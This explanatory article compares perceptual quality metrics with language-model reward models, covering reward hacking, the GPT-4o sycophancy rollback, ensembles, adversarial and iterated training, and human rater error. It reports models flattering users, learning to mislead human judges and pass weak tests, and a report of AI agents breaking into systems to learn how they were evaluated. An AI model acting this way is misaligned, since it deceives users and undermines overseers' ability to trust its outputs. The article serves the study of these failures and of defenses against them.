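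Ochiai and colleagues ran equivalence tests on their speech recordings as well as ordinary tests. The ordinary tests gave p-values from 0.47 to 0.81, which alone would have proved little. The equivalence tests ruled out changes larger than 1.8 to 4.3 points on the 100-point scale, depending on the condition. Even the largest of these is about half the difference that the same listeners heard between two real systems. Ochiai and colleagues calculated the smallest margin the data supported, which is informative, but a developer deciding whether to continue training should choose the margin before seeing the results.

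### Checking the raters

Finding no difference is convincing only if the raters could have noticed one. In the speech test, listeners gave the hidden clean recording an average score of 99.9 and the noisy anchor 1.6, so they were paying attention.

Text seems to have no standard anchor, but developers can build one. The ITU advises that anchors resemble the faults under test, so developers could take a good answer and add a factual error, empty praise or three paragraphs of padding. The unaltered answer then serves as the hidden reference. If raters prefer the padded version, the test probably can't detect a policy that has learned to pad. Showing two identical answers is another useful control because it reveals raters who favor whichever is on the left.

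Ten such checks per rater are usually enough to distinguish a careful rater from one choosing at random. Someone choosing at random gets at least nine of ten right about 1% of the time, while a rater who is right 95% of the time reaches that score 91% of the time. However, these checks mostly measure attention. A rater who catches an obvious planted error may still miss a subtle mistake in a technical argument.

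### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o shows that a model can pass several human and automatic checks and still be unfit for release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

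The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was "slightly off", but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it released the update because of the positive user results, finishing the rollout on April 25. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

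The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared, because new human judgments are not necessarily independent evidence. OpenAI says that such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns. The new reward signal came from the same kind of ratings. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, that tendency affects both the training and the trial, just as a shared error affects two metrics trained on the same data.

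In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training and to the model's instructions. In the longer account, it said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when user trials look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting some users try models early and comment on them. The account contains no evidence of how well these plans worked.

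### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer trains a policy for 500 steps. Every 10 steps, the training software records the highest proxy scores, the KL divergence and the share of unusual representations. Every 100 steps, the developer calculates a held-out metric trained on the same ratings as the proxy, runs probes for flattery and invented facts, and collects 400 human comparisons between the current and starting policies, each on a different prompt. The 400 comparisons give 80% power to distinguish a 57% win rate from 50%.

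The Bradley-Terry formula turns each automatic score's average gain into a rough predicted win rate, which the developer can compare directly with the human result. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | KL (nats) | Proxy prediction | Held-out prediction | Human win rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 57% | 56% | 56% (51–61%) |
| 200 | 6 | 65% | 62% | 62% (57–67%) |
| 300 | 11 | 71% | 67% | 65% (60–70%) |
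| 400 | 17 | 77% | 70% | 66% (61–71%) |
| 500 | 24 | 82% | 72% | 64% (59–69%) |

The proxy's prediction first rises above the human interval at step 300. People still like the policy better than before, so this is a reason to watch the run more closely, not necessarily to stop it. The held-out metric stays within the interval until step 500 because it shares some of the proxy's errors.

The human win rate seems to level off after step 300, but the change from step 300 to step 500 is −1 point with a 95% interval from about −8 to +6, which is too wide to establish that. The developer therefore decides that differences under 5 points don't matter, then compares the two checkpoints directly. Step 500 wins 490 of 1,000 comparisons, with a 90% interval of 46.4% to 51.6%, so the two are equivalent within the 5-point margin. The proxy had predicted that step 500 would win 65% of the time.

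The developer keeps the checkpoint from step 300, which is equally good and closer to the starting policy. The human checks took 3,000 comparisons, or 150 hours at three minutes each. The developer still needs to examine the flattery probe results carefully before release, because raters who enjoy flattery would have voted for it at every checkpoint.

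## Repairing a metric or reward model after it has been exploited

Developers rarely want to discard a score after discovering that a system has exploited it, because a replacement needs its own ratings and validation. They can correct the fault they found, combine several models, train on examples of the exploit, or collect ratings of the outputs that exploited the score. They can also hide the score from whoever is optimizing it.

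### Correcting the known fault

De Oliveira and colleagues stopped the click trick in torch-pesq by estimating loudness from the 85th percentile of the squared samples instead of their sum. In a clip of 50,000 samples, changing one sample moves the percentile by at most one place in the ranking, however loud the click is. To raise the estimate without limit, an optimizer would have to make about 7,500 samples loud.

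The corrected metric's 0.973 correlation with real PESQ shows that the patch barely changed the scores of ordinary recordings, but not that the metric agrees better with listeners. A metric that follows PESQ so closely will also share most of its other errors, including those that the PESQetarian exploited. VMAF's NEG version had a similar limitation, since filters could still raise its score without exceeding the cap.

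No single line of code makes a reward model overvalue length, so developers usually subtract a penalty from its score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses a penalty proportional to length. *IR³* proposes a more general version. It splits a reconstructed reward into features and separates those that reflect exploitation from the rest. Developers can then train the policy on the clean part alone, subtract the exploited part, or apply a penalty that grows only while exploitation is above a set limit. All three methods depend on sorting the features correctly, which is hard for features like length, because a longer answer may add padding or supply a missing fact.

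A penalty for one fault may also leave related faults in place. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to cheat on programming tasks, it also became more prone to flattery, although its training didn't directly reward that.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the others. Developers can combine the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is large when the models disagree. Here are invented scores from three reward models for three answers to one prompt.

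| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B (bad, one model overrates it) | 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| C (bad, all models overrate it) | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B because one very high score outweighs two low ones, while the other two rules pick A. When C is added, all three rules pick C. The models agree about C, so no way of combining their scores can reveal the error.

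*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules in a setup like Gao's, with a larger reward model providing the gold score. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained network, differing only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the output layer. With best-of-n, ensembles of small reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 candidates, but it declined under the mean when labels were noisy.

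The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and a penalty that large restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score.

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

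Reward models that shared a pretraining run made more similar errors. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choice higher than models from other runs did. This is probably because fine-tuning mostly reuses features the network already has. If pretraining leaves a network with a feature that doesn't distinguish thoroughness from length, every reward model built on that network can inherit the flaw, regardless of the order of the comparisons in its training data.

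Pretraining the ensemble's members separately helped. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. A still larger reward model judged these comparisons. But pretraining five networks is far more expensive than fine-tuning one pretrained network five times, so few developers would do it for this gain.

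Even the more varied ensembles failed in the way that answer C illustrates. Eisenstein and colleagues found five behaviors that policies developed because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. The share of a chatbot's answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. The preference data contained almost no evidence about answers like these, so the reward models had to extrapolate, and all did so in the same direction. The experiments by Coste and colleagues could easily have missed such behaviors, because their judge was another reward model and might also have scored lists highly.

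Later research has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one network with several output layers, give each member a small set of extra weights, or average the weights of several reward models into one. These normally start from a single pretrained network, so they don't address the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

Another weakness of the variance penalty is that it would mostly add noise to the scores of ordinary responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and a gold score. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses designed to make the models disagree. Disagreement is therefore more useful for finding exploits than for correcting the score of every response.

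### Training on the exploits

Adversarial training searches for inputs that a model scores too high, then trains the model to score them correctly, which requires knowing the correct score. This is easy for an image classifier, because a photograph of a cat with a little noise added is still a photograph of a cat. But with an image quality metric, the noise makes the picture worse, even if it leaves the metric's score unchanged, so viewers' rating of the original picture is too high for the altered one.

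*Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) compares several ways to lower the rating without asking viewers again. One subtracts a fixed 5% or 10% of the rating scale. Another estimates the damage with a full-reference metric, which is possible because the unaltered picture is available. For example, if the SSIM between the two versions is 0.9, a rating of 70 falls by a tenth, to 63.

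The size of the reduction in ratings affects how well the metric agrees with viewers after adversarial training. The no-reference metric LinearityIQA had a rank correlation of 0.931 with viewers' ratings before this training. The correlation fell to 0.917 with unchanged ratings, 0.922 with SSIM-adjusted ratings, and 0.911 when every altered picture was given the worst rating in the database. Lowering the ratings too far was therefore worse than not lowering them at all. The choice of training pictures made a bigger difference. In another comparison, training only on altered pictures reduced the correlation to 0.837, while starting from the finished metric and mixing in unaltered pictures kept it at 0.921.

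With the best settings, four no-reference metrics lost at most 1.8% of their correlation with viewers' ratings, and LPIPS lost 4.6%. The training made LinearityIQA harder to manipulate with almost all of 16 kinds of attack. The exception was an attack that changes colors with a smooth filter, because the training had used only small pixel-by-pixel noise.

Repairing a reward model doesn't require choosing a new rating, because reward models are trained on pairs of responses labeled only by which one is worse. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that scored higher than the average ordinary response on one reward model and very low on a second. They paired about 1,000 of these with ordinary responses, which they marked as better without any human labeling. They then added the pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch.

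This method found faults in leading reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which came first in the disagreement competition described earlier, gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. A 340-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave high scores to text without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had produced a worse response in all the Skywork cases they saw and in 79% of the Nvidia cases. If the added training pairs were no more reliable than the Nvidia cases, about a fifth of their automatic labels would be doubtful.

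According to automatic judges, policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. The repair did little harm to ordinary accuracy, and the RewardBench score rose slightly, from 83.29 to 83.99. In the experiment with a gold reward model, however, the best policy was only slightly better than before. Developers often don't know when a policy's quality peaks, so the main benefit is that they can stop training later without doing harm.

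The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 exploits made the final policy worse, probably because the exploits resembled each other. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. The reward model may still have had faults, because the search relies on disagreement between two models and can't find a response that both overrate.

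In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training on one kind of exploit protects against others. They took pairs of responses that the reward models ranked correctly and edited the worse response for up to 512 steps, trying to make it outscore the better one. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the better response and checked whether its score rose. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

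| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After training on a mixture of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and simple word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps chosen with the reward model's gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The training mixture did not include the plausible word swaps. They still nearly always worked, but took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Across the study's scoring models, training against word edits gave little reliable protection against inserted sentences. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, as in the reWordBench experiments, gave little protection against any of these attacks.

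Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%, but a language model judge still preferred policies trained with the repaired reward models, by 46.3% to 42.6% in one comparison and 46.1% to 39.9% in another, with the rest tied. These gains are small, but they show again that a reward model can become more useful for training without becoming more accurate on benchmarks.

### Collecting new ratings

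The repairs so far use little or no new human judgment. A developer can instead ask people about the outputs that the optimized policy actually produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this as a loop of three steps, and cites Claude and Llama as systems whose developers have used it:

1. Train a reward model on the human choices collected so far.
2. Optimize the policy against that reward model.
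3. Draw new pairs of responses from the optimized policy, have people choose between them, and return to step 1.

If the policy has learned to end every summary with a plea for help, the new pairs will contain such pleas, and raters can mark them down without anyone having to identify the fault in advance. OpenAI's summarization team did something similar when it added thousands of comparisons between optimized summaries to its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems usually repeat the process.

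*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* measured how long the benefit lasts. The experiment ran four rounds with a small policy, and in each round a gold reward model labeled responses to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at such distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

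The fourth-round policy was much better than the first even when the reward model learned only from that round's labels, so fresh responses helped even without the extra data that later rounds can use to improve a reward model. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, although ensembles did better when the reward models were larger.

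Restarting from the original policy in each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy. A policy that continued from an over-optimized version never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. A better reward model doesn't automatically undo what the policy learned from a worse one, partly because an over-optimized policy's responses vary so little that training has few better ones to reinforce.

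At three minutes per comparison, 1,000 comparisons take 50 hours of human work, so four rounds take 200 hours. The developer must also retrain the reward model and the policy each round. The developer can reduce the rating work by sending raters only the pairs that an ensemble disagrees about most, as a baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does. This misses errors that the whole ensemble shares, so the developer should choose some of the pairs at random.

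The loop can also go wrong because the policy determines which responses the reward model learns from next. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining on a policy's exploits can reinforce the errors behind them. In a simulation, true quality had a single sharp peak, and the reward model was a small neural network that learned from a memory of only 50 recent samples. The policy first moved toward the peak and then drifted away, despite thousands of updates with correct ratings. The drift was especially likely when the network was too small to represent true quality, and a larger network helped substantially.

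Gauthier and colleagues propose changing the policy's reward according to how retraining affects the reward model. If retraining lowers the reward model's preference for a kind of response, the earlier version probably overrated it, so the policy gets less reward for producing more of it. They tested this on a small language model, using a second model to label preferences and a third to judge the results. A version of the correction that used the labeling model's preferences directly won 63% of decided comparisons against the ordinary loop. A practical version that compared successive reward models won 55%, with nearly half of all comparisons tied, which is weak evidence for a large change to training. Both versions were tested with a reward model in which only the final layer could learn, a setting where the theory predicts trouble.

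Pooling old ratings and restarting the policy probably protect against much of this drift, but they can't protect against a bias in the raters. If raters enjoy flattery, each new round of ratings further trains the reward model to score flattery highly.

### Withholding the score

The organizers of a public challenge can prevent much of the exploitation by not revealing which metrics they will use. Anyone could run PESQ on the public VoiceBank-DEMAND test set and find the click value that would have ranked fourth. A contestant who can't run the metric has no gradient to follow and can't test thousands of variants. Ochiai and colleagues' advice to keep the list of predictors secret relies on this.

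The protection from secrecy weakens if contestants can submit many entries and see their scores, because they can learn something about the metric from each score. It can also disappear once attackers learn the secret. In the adversarial training study on image metrics, shrinking each picture before scoring it raised the robustness score of the metric KonCept512 under a strong attack from 0.35 to 0.83. When the attacker took the shrinking into account, the score fell to 0.25, lower than with no defense. Adversarial training gave a score of 0.59 whether or not the attacker knew about it.

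A training run can't work this way, because the policy learns only from the scores it receives. A run of 500 steps with 64 responses per step uses 32,000 scores. Developers can withhold a second score from training and use it only to decide when to stop, which reveals far less. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information about the second score. But used this way, the second score can only limit how far the policy exploits the first.

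The second score, like any held-out metric, should come from a different source than the first. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a general language model not trained on them. The general model detected more cases in which further optimization made the responses worse.

Developers who can't keep the reward out of training can still limit how long the policy trains on it. *Rufus-Air* collects no new human ratings and leaves training against the learned reward model until last, so that the policy has less time to exploit it.

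## Where judging a signal differs from judging an answer

Metrics and reward models fail in similar ways, and developers repair them in similar ways, but judging an answer differs from judging a picture. A processed picture often has an undamaged original to compare it with, which most answers lack. People also agree more about pictures than about answers. They can easily be wrong about whether an answer is true, but they can hardly be wrong about how a picture looks to them. Unlike a video encoder, which has no information about the metric that scores it, a capable language model may have learned a good deal about how people grade its work.

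### Substitutes for an original

The PESQetarian scored well with terrible speech even though it was trained against clean recordings. Having an original to compare against still helps, because engineers then know what a perfect result is. Li, for example, could cap the credit VMAF gives for contrast at the original's level. But a question such as how to ask for a raise has many good answers with hardly a sentence in common, so distance from any one of them is a poor measure of quality.

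Developers can use a reference answer, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a verifier (a program that checks the answer) as a partial substitute. Even with a reference answer, people often disagree. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators had half an hour of training, then scored answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a sample answer that would earn a 5. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by at least two points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most about the worst answers and least about the best, which are the ones that optimization produces.

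Rubrics work better when the criteria are narrow. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four language models separately label legal answers for correctness, completeness and other properties, then used fixed rules to turn the labels into preferences. Changing the judge reversed only 1.2% of the preferences. This is good evidence that the criteria are clear, but it doesn't show that lawyers would agree with the verdicts.

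Research reports are harder to judge. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes a new rubric for each question. Scoring reports with these rubrics favored the one experts preferred 65.7% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit. If that is right, little room for improvement remains.

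But 71.4% is the lowest the limit could be. It applies if the experts all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. If instead about 83% of experts favored the same report in each pair, two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but a rubric that always picked the favored report would match the majority of three experts on 92% of pairs. The true limit is somewhere between 71% and 92%, so the rubrics may still be missing a lot. A policy can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving, as happened with the medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*.

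Verifiers come closest to an original, provided they check enough. A program that gives wrong output on 5% of inputs passes two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time, but passes 34 of them only 17% of the time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a coding model to pass only the two simplest tests for each problem, which had 34 tests on average. The share of fully correct programs barely changed. Rewarding the model for passing all the tests improved correctness.

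A thorough verifier can make a reward safer than a perceptual metric, because a confident tone can't help a program pass a test. For open questions, reward models are more fragile than full-reference metrics and have roughly the same weakness as no-reference metrics.

### How closely judgments repeat

Video tests repeat well from one laboratory to another. In *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*, Pinson (2023) analyzed 88 cases in which two laboratories had run the same test. For each pair of clips, Pinson checked which clip, if either, each laboratory's viewers rated significantly higher. The laboratories reached opposite conclusions on 0.15% of pairs on average. Pinson considers anything above 0.31% unusual, and anything above 1% a sign that the laboratories used different methods, equipment or kinds of viewers. Pinson found no evidence that experts and novices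 rank clips differently.

The 0.15% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because laboratories would rarely contradict each other even if viewers rated clips at random. Each laboratory would then find the first clip significantly better 2.5% of the time and the second 2.5% of the time, so two laboratories would contradict each other on 2 × 0.025², or 0.125%, of pairs. The rate of agreement is better evidence. In well-designed tests, both laboratories found the same clip significantly better on about 63% of pairs, compared with 0.125% if viewers rated at random.

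These results come from panels, usually of 15 or more people. Pinson estimates that 10% to 13% of the time, a single viewer picks the clip that a full panel finds significantly worse. With two viewers, the rate is 8% to 10%.

Studies of written answers rarely have panels that large. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a collection of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of answers, each judged by two experts and two crowd workers. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. That is close to the error rate for two viewers, so much of the apparent gap between video and text comes from the number of raters. However, the 9.2% covers only the easiest 28% of the collection. Over the whole collection, the two experts gave different verdicts half the time.

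In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. The rest involved ties. People don't always agree with themselves either. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be from about 57% to 79%, but even at 79%, people would fail to repeat their own preference about a fifth of the time.

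### What disagreement does to a single score

Collecting more judgments averages out random mistakes by careless or unsure raters, but *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreement about answers has other causes. Raters were split on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in another. The most common reason was how much detail people wanted, which played a part in 38% and 44% of the split pairs the researchers examined. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. In video, by contrast, Pinson mentions only rare cases in which viewers seem to divide into two camps about a clip's quality.

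Suppose 60% of users want a brief answer to some question and 40% want a detailed one. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote scores the brief answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. Many developers instead train on the majority verdict for each pair. With three raters per pair, the brief answer wins the majority vote 65% of the time, and the score gap grows to 0.61. With 15 raters, it wins 79% of the time, and the gap grows to 1.31. Adding raters makes the reward model predict a stronger preference, although users are as divided as before. In all three cases, strong optimization gives everyone the brief answer, though 40% of them prefer the detailed one.

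Reward model scores can obscure disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority verdicts to predict helpfulness ratings. On pairs of answers where raters agreed, its scores differed by 1.57 points on average. On pairs where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the scores still differed by 1.34. Training on every individual vote instead didn't fix the problem. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores whether everyone likes an answer or a large minority dislikes it.

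Overall rankings hide much of this disagreement. In Jha's data, the experts and the crowd workers ranked six language models in the same order despite their disagreements about single pairs. But Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time. Reward models learn from single pairs, so a stable ranking of language models gives little reassurance about reward models.

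Video tests are stable partly because they ask a narrow question. People who rank clips in the same order can still disagree about when quality is good enough. In *Fix Your Netflix Experiment*, Janowski, Pinson and colleagues asked people to watch a film of their choice and get up to press a button whenever poor quality bothered them. One group typically pressed the button when quality fell below a level between "good" and "excellent", while the other tolerated quality down to a level between "fair" and "good".

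Narrower questions also help people agree about text. The experts who compared research reports agreed more about law and science than about the arts. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators' agreement on how to rank reports rose from 63% to about 85% after they discussed their differences. Disagreement makes reward models more fragile than perceptual metrics, but developers can reduce that disagreement by asking about accuracy and taste separately.

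### Judges who can be wrong

A viewer who finds a picture ugly can't be mistaken about that, but may misjudge how faithful it is to the original. When correctness matters, video researchers can test recognition instead, for example by asking viewers to read a license plate. The ITU has a standard for such tasks, and Janowski and colleagues note that each response is either right or wrong. Raters of written answers often have to judge correctness without such a test.

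Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes this worse. Besides the coding model, they trained a model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from ordinary votes on Chatbot Arena. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges could read the story or run the program, and they earned more for correct decisions.

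| Reward used in training | Change in human approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of story arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

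Even before the training, the judges of the stories were wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read carefully in three minutes. The experiment is therefore about raters who can't check most of what they read, which is common but not always the case.

In a later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models hadn't seen the stories at all. The policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't have recognized a correct answer, so training could improve only the persuasiveness of the answers.

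Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the other two versions. They did find that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They report that the original researchers said they left the information out deliberately, because real judges also lack time to check long texts. The original paper didn't mention the cuts.

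The human results show that people can become worse at judging a model's output after the model's training, and that trying harder doesn't prevent this. They are weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The replication suggests that the outcome depends on whether the judge can check the answer. A reward model without the story can only reward arguments that sound right. When both models had the story, giving correct answers became a good way to earn reward.

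Human error is a bigger problem for reward models than for perceptual quality metrics. A panel's majority opinion of a picture is correct by definition, because the metric is meant to predict what viewers like. But when most raters believe a false answer, a larger panel only makes the wrong label more certain, and a reward model that predicts that label perfectly will reward the false answer.

### An optimizer that can learn about its judge

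An encoder tuned for VMAF has no representation of how VMAF works, so engineers had to discover that sharpening raised the score and then write the filter. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what graders like, and the more capable ones can act on it. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to find out how their evaluation worked.

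Ordinary training can also teach a model what its judges tend to check. Wen and colleagues rewarded a coding model on two fixed tests per problem. After training, its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that human judges had written, even though the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its wrong programs usually failed the first one. The model had probably learned to handle the cases that simple tests cover, whoever writes them. By contrast, pictures altered to fool one image metric rarely fooled another. A trick that works on an imitation of human judgment is more likely to work on humans when both rely on the same shortcut.

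Reward models that score text should be less vulnerable to some of the nearly invisible changes that fooled image metrics. A language model trained with reinforcement learning usually gets only a score for each finished answer, with no gradient showing how to raise it, and it can't change a word by a tiny amount.

Keeping a contest's metrics secret works because a speech enhancement network can't search the organizers' computers for them. An agent with internet access and programming tools may be able to find a withheld score, so developers have to secure the score as well as leave it out of training.

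### Arguing from the easier case

Judging a picture is a favorable case for automatic scoring because the judgment is simple, panels repeat it closely, and the original is often available. Scores still failed when people optimized them. This history suggests that automatic scores deserve no more trust for answers, where the conditions are worse.

The argument wrongly assumes that the two kinds of score are otherwise equally good. VMAF and the basic version of LPIPS learn only how to combine a fixed set of features, while reward models can have billions of parameters and start from language models that have learned a lot about the subjects they score. Some metric failures came from crude design, such as a formula without a cap on contrast, and a larger model might have avoided them. Larger reward models did better in OpenAI's summarization work and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

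Even large reward models can strongly favor one answer when most raters see a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested a model with 27 billion parameters on pairs that most raters had called ties. On average, it gave its preferred answer a 76% chance of winning, compared with 84% on pairs where raters agreed on a winner. A model with 70 billion parameters also gave clearly different scores to tied answers.

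A larger reward model can fix errors that come from misunderstanding an answer, but not errors in the labels, which it may learn more accurately. The argument from perceptual metrics to reward models is therefore strongest where raters share a taste or a false belief, and weaker where a metric failed because it was too simple to detect something obvious to people.

The argument also fails for questions with checkable answers, because text is then easier to judge than video. Whether a program passes a thorough set of tests is a more stable fact than how good a video looks, and a developer can often check it without asking anyone. For open questions, the argument gives developers a reason to demand evidence from optimized answers before trusting a reward model, but no way to predict how much optimization will make that model's scores unreliable.
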